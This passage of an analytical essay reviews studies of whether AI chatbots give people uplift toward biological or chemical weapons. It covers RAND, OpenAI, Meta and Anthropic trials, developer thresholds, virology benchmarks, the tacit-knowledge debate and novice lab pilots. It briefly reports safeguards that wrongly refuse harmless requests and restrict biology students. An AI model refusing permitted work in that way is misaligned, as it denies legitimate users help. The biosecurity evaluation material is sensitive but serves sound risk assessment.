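Average marks are also a poor guide to the risk Amodei describes, in which AI doubles or triples a small chance of success. Suppose one person in 25 can do a task with web search, and three in 25 can do it with a model. A study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the chance of success tripled from one in 10,000, the study would need roughly 60,000 in each group. No laboratory will run that experiment, so researchers have to infer changes in the chance of a rare success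 from something easier to measure, such as the quality of a plan. But nobody knows how many marks on a plan correspond to a doubling of the chance that an attack works, as OpenAI's researchers acknowledged.

### Meta's test of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers chemical as well as biological attacks. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had the internet. The others also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and consult a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. These tools make the study a fairer test of a chatbot's usefulness than OpenAI's, in which GPT-4 had no tools. Experts scored each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, the likelihood of avoiding detection and the chance of success.

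Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it looked separately at the two model sizes tested or at the chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely. Its cyberattack trial, with 62 of its own staff, gave a similar result.

The separate analyses are less reassuring than they seem, because splitting a sample leaves smaller groups, which are less likely to show a significant effect even if the model helps. Meta says it ran a preliminary study with a "robust power analysis" to make sure it had enough teams. But its account of the test gives neither the number of teams nor the size of effect the study could detect, so readers can't tell whether Meta ruled out a moderate gain or only a very large one.

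This matters more for Meta than for OpenAI, because Meta was deciding whether to release weights that it could never recall. The account also doesn't mention removing the models' refusals before the test, which users of the weights could do.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, would address the missing numbers. Under the standard, developers would state clearly what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the statistical power to detect. This would take little extra work for anyone who has run a power analysis.

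### How people read the results

At the time, many people took the studies to show that chatbots had no effect. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, concluded that language models did not then significantly increase the risk of someone making a biological weapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was on the internet. Walsh quotes a RAND press release saying that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. That claim went further than RAND's study, which tested only whether two models helped people write plans. RAND conceded in its full report that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

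A forum post about the second study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although OpenAI had found higher average accuracy in both groups. The poster was more careful in the text, acknowledging that the sample was too small to detect small effects, and somebody later added a note about Marcus's objection. The news site Semafor made the opposite error. Its article, Anders (2024), was headlined *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, which presents a slight benefit as established, although OpenAI had said that its results weren't conclusive.

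In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which lists four studies in a table. They wrote in the caption that every study with an internet comparison had found a "non-significant increase in risk", though RAND had found a slight decrease. In the fourth study, a test of Claude 3, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving full details of its methods or statistics. Peppin and colleagues concluded that access to information through current chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack.

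The evidence is limited, partly because the samples were small. Gryphon Scientific was also involved in all three of the studies that included an internet comparison. It wrote and marked OpenAI's questions, and two of RAND's eight markers were affiliated with it. This doesn't suggest bias, but it makes the studies less independent of each other, because they depend on one firm's judgement of what makes a good plan.

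Their better argument, which doesn't depend on significance tests, is that information is only one part of an attack. Other sceptics made the same point. They knew of no study that connected better information from a chatbot to success at the later stages. OpenAI reached a similar view from its own work. Dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, yet bioterrorism has been rare, so it suspected that lack of access to laboratories and expertise was the more likely obstacle.

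### Plans and answers

Walsh's main criticism of the two January studies was that both organisations had tested one part of the problem but described their results as if they had tested all of it. RAND's experts judged written plans and OpenAI's judged written answers, and nobody in either study made anything. Mouton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's observation that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

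The 2024 studies also couldn't show whether a chatbot helps with the physical work, for instance by working out why an experiment failed. Their results are therefore compatible with the view that patient coaching is the main danger. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a 2025 trial that tested the question in a laboratory, but it was also too small to give significant results.

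Walsh also found problems with the marking. In OpenAI's study, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it. Somebody who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as somebody who knew nothing. OpenAI defended the rule by arguing that failure at a basic step would prevent success at the rest. That is true if the mistake goes unnoticed, but a real attacker might notice it and try again. The rule also hides any help a model gave with the later steps.

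RAND's scores had a different weakness. None of the plans in its study was likely to succeed, but they may have failed for quite different reasons. Of two plans with the same score, one could be a single correction away from working and the other twenty. Walsh suggested comparing what was wrong with the plans. A model that leaves attackers with one serious error is more worrying than a model that leaves them with many, even if the average score is the same.

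Walsh also asked how far the results would generalise. He objected that RAND hadn't named its models, so nobody could repeat the tests or compare the results with those of other models. OpenAI's five questions covered different agents and processes, so he wasn't quite right to say that it had used a single scenario, but five fixed questions are still a narrow sample of what an attacker might ask. RAND let its teams choose their own methods, which was more realistic but made the plans harder to compare.

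Finally, he asked who should pay for such work. If AI companies test their own models, people will suspect the results. An independent organisation such as RAND avoids that suspicion, but it may not be able to get models like the version of GPT-4 without refusals that OpenAI gave its experts. For this reason, RAND's 2024 study, the more independent of the two, tested more restricted models.

### The same design with more people

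Some later studies have been even smaller. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2026 that earlier uplift studies had included as few as eight to ten participants. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, collected attack plans from a larger group of 527 non-expert participants in a study of a model that Amazon hadn't yet released. In biology, they compared 49 plans written with the model against 90 written with web search. Groups of that size can detect an effect of about 0.44 standard deviations at the 5% level, before any correction, so the study was much more sensitive than OpenAI's.

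They still found no material uplift in biology, although specialists judged that 19% of the model-assisted biology plans they assessed contained expert-level instruction. They also found none for chemical or nuclear weapons. The only material uplift was for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer crossed the threshold.

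This is better evidence for the sceptics than anything from 2024, but the rule for declaring an uplift was strict. A gain had to remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and amount to at least a tenth of the marking scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved a plan they already had. These conditions guard against false alarms but also make a real effect easier to miss. The 0.88-point gain that alarmed Marcus would have narrowly failed on size alone, since a tenth of a scale from 1 to 10 is 0.9.

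Gupta and colleagues also misdescribe two of the 2024 studies. They write that RAND tested GPT-4, though RAND never named its models, and that OpenAI's study had no control group or random assignment, though it had both.

The 2024 design has become harder to repeat because it is harder to keep AI help from the control group. OpenAI told its control group not to use chatbots, including the AI features that search engines were beginning to add, and had a supervisor watch the experts' screens. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that AI is now built into ordinary search and has written some of the pages it returns, so a control group may get AI help without asking for it. Participants in longer studies can also use a chatbot at home. Both problems shrink the measured gap between the groups, so some researchers limit the control group to the online resources of 2023.

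Other developers compare a new model with other models instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". That comparison can't show how much more Beam or the open-weight models help than the search engine RAND's teams used in 2023.

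## The 2025 warnings from AI developers and the tests behind them

Between February and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each warned that their models were at or near the point where they could help someone with basic scientific training make a weapon that specialists already know how to make. None of the three claimed to have shown that a model could do this. Most of their evidence came from written tests, as it had in 2024, but the models now did well enough that the companies felt they could no longer rule out the danger.

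### Six months of warnings

The first two warnings appeared in *system cards*, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. In its February card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic judged that the model needed no new level of protection, but saw a "substantial probability" that the next one would. The same month, in its *Deep research system card*, OpenAI rated a tool that does lengthy web research and writes up the results. It rated the tool Medium for biological and chemical threats, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known threats, which would raise their rating to High. The company expected them to reach that level soon. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could release only models rated Medium or lower with their safeguards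 in place.

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, the safeguards its policy requires once a model can significantly help non-specialists with weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two sets of measures. One uses *classifiers*, separate AI models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only material related to biological weapons. The other protects the model's weights from theft by criminals and other non-state groups.

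On 18 June, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected coming models to reach High capability in biology. On 17 July, it released ChatGPT agent, which adds a web browser and the ability to run code to the deep research tool, and treated it as High capability from the start.

Google DeepMind issued its warning on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that tests several hypotheses at once. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the company runs "early warning evaluations" to flag models that may be approaching a dangerous level of ability. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had enough knowledge of some CBRN scenarios to trigger this alert. The company wanted more study before deciding whether the model had reached the dangerous level, and added safeguards in the meantime.

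### Novices and known weapons

The three companies define their thresholds in similar but not identical terms.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | Compared with | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | "Significantly assist" people with a basic science or engineering background "in obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons" | Tools available in 2023 | Could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4 |
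| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Give "meaningful assistance" to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Treated ChatGPT agent as High |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN Uplift Level 1 | "Significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", giving them a substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | Not using generative AI | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the early alert |

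The threshold definition in the table uses "or", so help with any one stage might count. Elsewhere, including in the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic describes the threshold as helping people "create/obtain *and* deploy" weapons, which suggests that a model must help with the whole process. Outside testers found Opus 4 more accurate than earlier models on some weapons topics but still poor in other key parts of the process, so it was closer to the threshold under the first wording than under the second.

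None of the three thresholds requires a model to invent anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have higher thresholds for invention. Anthropic's next level, ASL-4, covered substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources, for instance in designing new weapons, and the company found Opus 4 far from reaching it. OpenAI asked specialists from Signature Science, a national-security science firm, to test whether ChatGPT agent could help design a new biological threat. It summarised the published literature well, but they found no significant uplift in designing anything new that was both feasible and dangerous.

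Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the June notice in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He didn't think AI was yet creating unknown biological threats. "We are more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with," he said. The developers thus agreed with Amodei and Esvelt that expert-level help is dangerous enough.

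### Who has to prove what

Anthropic sorts its tests into two kinds. A *rule-out* test can show that a model is below a threshold, because a model that does badly on it probably lacks the relevant ability. A *rule-in* test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, but is much harder to run and usually needs human participants.

A quiz can rule out danger better than it can confirm it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that 95% of dangerous models would pass a hard biology quiz, but so would 60% of safe ones. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1.4%, but if it passes, the chance rises only to about 15%. Google DeepMind similarly describes the knowledge covered by its multiple-choice questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm.

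Earlier Claude models had done badly enough in testing for Anthropic to conclude that they were under the threshold, but it couldn't conclude this about Opus 4. Anthropic said it hadn't determined that the model was over the threshold, but its policy required it to be confident that the model was under. It therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards provisionally, and said it might remove them if further testing showed they weren't required.

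OpenAI reached a similar decision about ChatGPT agent. It concedes in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its previous models had been close to that threshold, and this one was slightly better. OpenAI argued that improvements that might each look minor could together take a model past the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, since a developer that waited for one dramatic jump might never see it.

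In 2024 an inconclusive study obliged nobody to act, but by mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI treated an inconclusive result as a reason to add safeguards. This change is easy to defend when the safeguards impose little burden and can be reversed, while the possible harm is severe and irreversible. But it also means that Anthropic's "ASL-3" and OpenAI's "High" are not findings that a model can help a novice build a weapon. The companies had already conceded that they lacked proof, which is overlooked both by people who cite the labels as proof of danger and by people who dismiss them for lacking it.

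The precautionary approach also has the drawback that once models pass every quiz, a developer can't easily clear a new model, and the label stops distinguishing between models. Anthropic has more or less reached this point. In 2026 it was still only "treating" models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, the newer name for roughly the same threshold. Google's alert hasn't led to a positive finding either. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's Helen King said that the company's models had not yet reached a critical capability level. The 2025 alert may have been a false alarm, or Google may just set its level higher than the other developers do.

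### The Opus 4 trial

The best evidence behind Anthropic's decision was a controlled trial in which participants had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people, supplied by two recruitment firms. Biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

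People with only the internet averaged 25% (± 13 points). Those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (± 13), and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, averaged 42% (± 11). Anthropic estimated the uplift at 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while five times or more would create significant additional risk.

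These groups are even smaller than OpenAI's in 2024, but the gap was so large that this hardly matters for the basic finding. With the margins included, the range is 12 to 38% for the internet group and 50 to 76% for the Opus 4 group, so the two don't overlap. Sonnet 4's range, 31 to 53%, overlaps with the internet group's. Opus 4 helped a great deal, at least with written planning.

The ratio is much less certain. Dividing opposite ends of the two ranges gives ratios from about 1.3 to about 6.3. Those are extreme cases, but they show that nobody could be confident the true ratio was below 2.8. Opus 4's measured ratio of 2.53 was technically under that threshold, but Anthropic was right not to rely on it.

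The earlier trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives another reason to distrust small differences. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for that model, then in May reported 1.53 using Deloitte's updated rubric. The new rubric changed the result by more than half a point, about twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the threshold.

| Model and participants | Internet only | With the model | Uplift |
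|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recruited participants (February) | 24% | 50% | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff (February) | 27% | 57% | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, updated rubric (May) | | | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May) | 25% | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May) | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

The upper line, an uplift of five times, may have been impossible to cross. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique for the research group Epoch AI, noticed that five times the internet group's 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift was four times, however good the plans were. Anthropic also expressed the line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but that doesn't solve the problem. If this means the gap between the two groups' scores, the model's users would have needed 105%. If it means the gap divided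 by the model users' score, as Ho and Berg guess, then 0.8 is equivalent to an uplift of five times.

The February card suggests this happened because Anthropic worked out its two thresholds for a "real-world" trial and then, to be cautious, applied them to a written one. The lower threshold could still clear a weak model, but with a control group this good, the trial could never have proved that a model was dangerous.

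Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so the plans that scored 63% would presumably have failed as written, like those that scored 25%. The 2.53-fold uplift therefore doesn't mean that an attacker with Opus 4 would be two and a half times as likely to succeed. Anthropic admits that it isn't sure how uplift on a test translates into the real world and that its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model. Amodei's later remark about a doubling or tripling may rest partly on trials like this one, in which case it depends heavily on a calculation that outsiders can't check.

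The other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. It scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long tasks in which it carried out computer-based parts of obtaining a virus. Anthropic considered scores below 0.5 reassuring and scores above 0.8 a sign of ASL-3 ability. The model beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused alarm and no better than its predecessor. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

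Anthropic returned to the trial in September in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) and presented the result as an important update to RAND's finding of no significant difference. Models had certainly improved since RAND's study, but that isn't the only reason the results differ, because RAND's teams used models that refused many questions and Anthropic's participants used one that didn't. For Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise with teams of three specialists, so those results can't extend the 2025 series.

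### A quiz that virologists fail

A striking result in the 2025 debate came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published in April. Test-takers must work out what went wrong in a difficult virology experiment, often by interpreting an image. A similar question about baking might show a photograph of a collapsed loaf and list possible explanations. SecureBio wrote the questions to be practically useful and impossible to answer by searching the web, and many require tacit knowledge that people can put into words.

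Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions limited to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, the highest score when Ho and Berg wrote in June 2025. According to Anthropic, Claude went from scoring below the experts to comfortably above them within a year.

The low scores come partly from the format. A respondent must select every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, someone who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting the whole question right, compared with 1 in 5 on an ordinary multiple-choice question. OpenAI used an easier format for a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio. The average human scored 40% on them, and the deep research tool scored 62% without its safeguards. So a score for "human experts" on virology questions means little without the format.

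It is harder to say what it means for a model to outscore experts on this test. An expert who scores 22% can presumably still run a virology laboratory, so the work can't depend on answering such questions correctly the first time. A model that scores 44% still gets more than half of them wrong, and a novice mostly couldn't tell which. On OpenAI's easier version, even GPT-4o beat the average human, but OpenAI hadn't treated that model as High, so beating the experts evidently wasn't enough to cause alarm.

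On other tests, models scored below scientists. OpenAI planted errors in commonly published laboratory procedures and asked models, in an open-ended format, how to fix them. The median scientist with a doctorate scored 42%, and the deep research tool scored 28% at best. ChatGPT agent did better but still scored below the scientists. The difference between these results and the earlier ones probably has a lot to do with how the questions are asked in each test, since it would be odd if a model understood rare viruses better than routine laboratory work.

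Still, the virology test weakens the sceptics' reassurance that models could reproduce textbook material but lacked the unwritten practical knowledge used in laboratories. A model that outscores specialists on questions about that knowledge clearly has some of it. Laboratory trials have since tested the separate question of whether models can pass it on to people doing the lab work.

### Epoch's critique and the replies

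Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. They first criticized benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly surpassed human experts on most public benchmarks, some of which resembled science quizzes. A high score on such a test leaves the risk unclear.

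Ho and Berg's second complaint was that companies withheld marking schemes and sometimes didn't explain how they had chosen their thresholds, so outsiders couldn't check much of what the companies said. Some of this secrecy protects dangerous information, but Ho and Berg doubted that a test's maximum score, for example, could help a terrorist. As far as they could tell, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biological risk results.

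They also thought the tests barely addressed the main reasons for scepticism, which are the need for hands-on skill and for access to a well-equipped laboratory. But they thought sceptics might be overstating the importance of skill, since virologists discussing the risks of synthetic viruses don't seem to treat manual skill as more important than other obstacles. They noted that quite a lot of people already have access to the equipment.

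Ho and Berg thought the tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they also thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding its safeguards. These views are consistent if the developer bears the burden of proof, because a model passing a weak test doesn't establish that it is either dangerous or safe.

The companies had already conceded some of this. OpenAI wrote in June that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but it thought waiting for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough would be unacceptable. In September, Anthropic said that written trials were imperfect proxies and showed only that AI could plausibly help a malicious non-expert more than the internet would. It described the danger as low-probability and high-impact, and acknowledged that its own staff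 disagreed about how large it was. It was also helping to pay for a larger laboratory study.

None of this resolves the complaint about secrecy. Anthropic shares its full results with outside testing partners, but the public still can't check them. But Anthropic was ahead of its competitors on human trials. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

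Ho and Berg would put more trust in tests by independent organisations. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to ChatGPT agent, and the results show that outside testing is valuable but can be awkward. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. But the product seems to have changed during the testing and begun giving quick answers instead of doing long investigations, so it did worse than o3 on two other sets of questions.

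OpenAI also invited seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that didn't refuse. They thought it could significantly help users, particularly graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, because the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for someone with some experience. The specialists worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice. This is close to Amodei's view, though it rests on the impressions of seven people.

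### Are the warnings advertising?

A company that calls its product dangerous may also be telling customers and investors how powerful it is. Four of the 2025 warnings accompanied a product launch. The companies also wrote the thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided what the results meant, and it is easy to issue a warning that nobody can check.

The usual objection to the safeguards is that they cost money and annoy customers. Anthropic's classifiers need extra computing power during ordinary use of the model, and they sometimes block harmless questions. Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think was more likely than its predecessor to refuse harmless requests, and its score for following instructions while staying safe fell by 9.9%. OpenAI decided to withhold step-by-step laboratory detail from the general public even on topics with legitimate uses, which also restricts ordinary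 biology students.

The drawbacks were real, but Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate" and expected the wrongful blocks to affect only a narrow range of traffic. A company might well accept both for a reputation as the responsible one. The reply is more convincing about the standard the companies set themselves. Heidecke told Axios that a system for catching misuse needed "near perfection", and that 99% accuracy or even one error in 100,000 wouldn't be enough. A marketing department would be unlikely to volunteer a standard that is so hard to meet.

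Ho and Berg point out that developers may also have a commercial incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings delays and restrictions. Some signs of this appeared in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the model card it had promised governments, and that OpenAI had published its card for deep research weeks after launching the product. Customers were therefore already using the tool when OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp".

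Teran, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. She also asked how well the safeguards would withstand attempts to get round them, and how quickly OpenAI would notice those attempts. These questions matter more than motive, because a company can sincerely believe its own warning and still misjudge the danger or fail to prevent it.

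In June 2025, half of the companies that Ho and Berg reviewed had published no biological risk results, let alone a warning. They may simply have been less careful, but they evidently didn't think that calling their models dangerous would sell them. This suggests that the warnings from other companies weren't mainly advertising, since competitors would then have had every reason to copy them.

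## Whether written advice becomes laboratory skill

By 2025 models could outscore virologists on a test about failed experiments. That doesn't show that a beginner can use the models' advice in a laboratory, because someone can get excellent advice and still carry it out badly.

### What instructions leave out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases her view that know-how matters more than materials or published science on interviews that she and a colleague held with people from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, from technicians to managers. In the podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, from Hear This Idea, she points out that biologists sometimes say their cells look happy. They can recognise a happy cell but can't explain how, and often don't realise they are using special knowledge. Olvera applies the point to AI in *Tacit Knowledge*,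 and argues that people learn laboratory skills from a mentor beside them, which no amount of reading replaces.

A Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the factory took five years to produce the weapon. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work alongside them, and then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the method to their site.

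Even very good scientists took years to learn biological weapons work. When the Soviet programme opened a new virus laboratory in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from a nearby university, who needed about five years to become competent, even with weapons scientists training them. Former American weapons scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades. She adds that skill with one agent transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails with one and switches largely has to start again.

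Kathleen Vogel found the same pattern in open science in her 2013 article in the CIA's journal, *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*. She examined the 2002 experiment in which American scientists made poliovirus from scratch, which had alarmed many people because the method was in print. The experiment worked only after the scientists had developed a feel for when one preparation was ready. Others who tried to repeat it with written instructions and free materials failed if they lacked that feel.

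These cases are good evidence that trained people have often failed when they had only instructions to work from. But the Soviet and American programmes wanted weapons that armies could store and use in bulk, which is a much bigger job than producing a small amount of something contagious. Amodei's loner may therefore face less difficulty than the history suggests. The loner may also face more, without the factory, colleagues and state support that the Stepnogorsk staff had.

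A chatbot also differs from the instructions that reached Stepnogorsk because it answers questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that beginners can't tell good answers from bad ones, and that even perfect answers are only words. Vogel, who is calmer about AI than most writers on the subject, accepts in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI could become a concern for weapons development but thinks that possibility "remains distant".

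Ben Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe how they would do it, stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else they would need to know, and by the end he had decided that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. These cases are a reason to be cautious about expert opinion on this question, including opinions that support her. Specialists whom AI companies ask for a quick impression of a model's usefulness may be giving answers like the Soviet scientist's first one.

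### The attack on the barrier

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people can put much more of this know-how into words than the theory allows. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb. They also cite scientists' past efforts to write down every step of making a virus. From these cases they drew up a list of what makes a technical project succeed, and they think a language model can describe everything on it. They questioned three models from 2024 about making a live virus, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

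In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Brent and McKelvey also accused AI developers of underestimating the danger. They said the developers wrongly assumed that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, and tested models' abilities with poor benchmarks.

Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence. Two specialists judged that the advice was accurate, but no beginner tried to follow it, and the theory of tacit knowledge predicts that beginners will fail even with accurate advice. The Norwegian is one man who succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up don't become case studies. He also worked with chemicals, which behave much more predictably than living things.

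The example is also evidence against the claim that AI matters. The attack took place in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT, so the bomber learned his chemistry without a chatbot. If a determined person can already pick up laboratory skills by reading, the barrier is weak even without AI, and its weakness doesn't show that AI gives much uplift. AI could still matter by making useful written advice easier to find and understand.

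Jia and colleagues at SecureBio made a more careful criticism in October 2026. They think people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn to handle liquids and work cleanly in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure correctly takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this kind of judgement is a real barrier for novices. But they argue that critics treat all the skills as if they were as difficult as the hardest ones, and that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

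Some argue that many people could acquire laboratory skill because so many have already learned the basics. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter an international competition in engineering biology every year. This shows that the basics don't require rare talent. But nearly all of those students had teachers, equipment and classmates, and the disputed question is whether a person can learn without them.

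Jia and colleagues have about sixty years of laboratory experience between them, so their estimates are worth taking seriously. That experience may also make them poor judges of how hard a novice would find the work, because people with tacit knowledge often don't notice they have it. Each side can explain away the other's examples, so the best way to make progress is to watch novices try the work.

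### Novices at a screen

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of on-screen biology tasks. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and took many tests over two months, alternating between having language models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task each, either with models or without. Those with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

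Novices with only the internet got about 5% of the answers right, and novices with models got just over 17%, so those with models were right about 3.4 times as often. The headline figure of 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since Zhang and colleagues give its margin of error (2.63 to 6.87) as one. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so they rise faster than the share of right answers.

On SecureBio's quiz about failed virology experiments, the novices' average score rose from 5.1% without models to 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the novices' average rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, but scored lower on the fourth, on molecular biology, with 25.3% to the experts' 32.5%. The comparison slightly favors the novices, who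 had plenty of time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The study found a large effect, which sceptics who say that chatbots add nothing to a search engine would find hard to explain away. But the study has weaknesses. Ten people produced most of the answers on the shorter tests, all participants knew whether they had access to a model, and some had experience testing language models.

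Models didn't help on one long virology task, where novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models lost their advantage because everyone doing the task had received the key scientific paper, and much of the difficulty is normally finding the right source. They also report that they left out part of the instructions by mistake and that models sometimes refused to answer, so the result is hard to interpret. If they are right about the paper, though, a good part of a model's value to a novice comes from finding and selecting information that is already public.

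Models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% unaided, nearly twice the average for novices using models. The novices were evidently asking poor questions or overruling good answers. They were also overconfident. When novices with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a novice might spend two weeks following a wrong answer.

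Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. They conclude that models may be lowering a historical barrier to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results fit the claim about expertise well, but provide little evidence about tacit knowledge because no participant handled any equipment. Zhang and colleagues call the move to physical laboratories "an urgent open question".

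### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory published a small pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to complete a common, harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone could try twice.

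On the first try, three of the five people with ChatGPT got through all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After two tries, four people with ChatGPT and three without had done so. A final chemical test confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without had made the intended product.

A gap of three to one in groups of five would turn up about one time in four if the model made no difference, so, as the researchers say, these results can't support any conclusion about uplift. The researchers also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap, and found the procedure too easy, since people with only the internet could mostly do it.

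The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk. They expected beginners to prefer it to text, but the volunteers found it distracting. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The text version avoided that problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A human tutor in the room would not have described a missing button or given such long answers.

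### The Active Site trial

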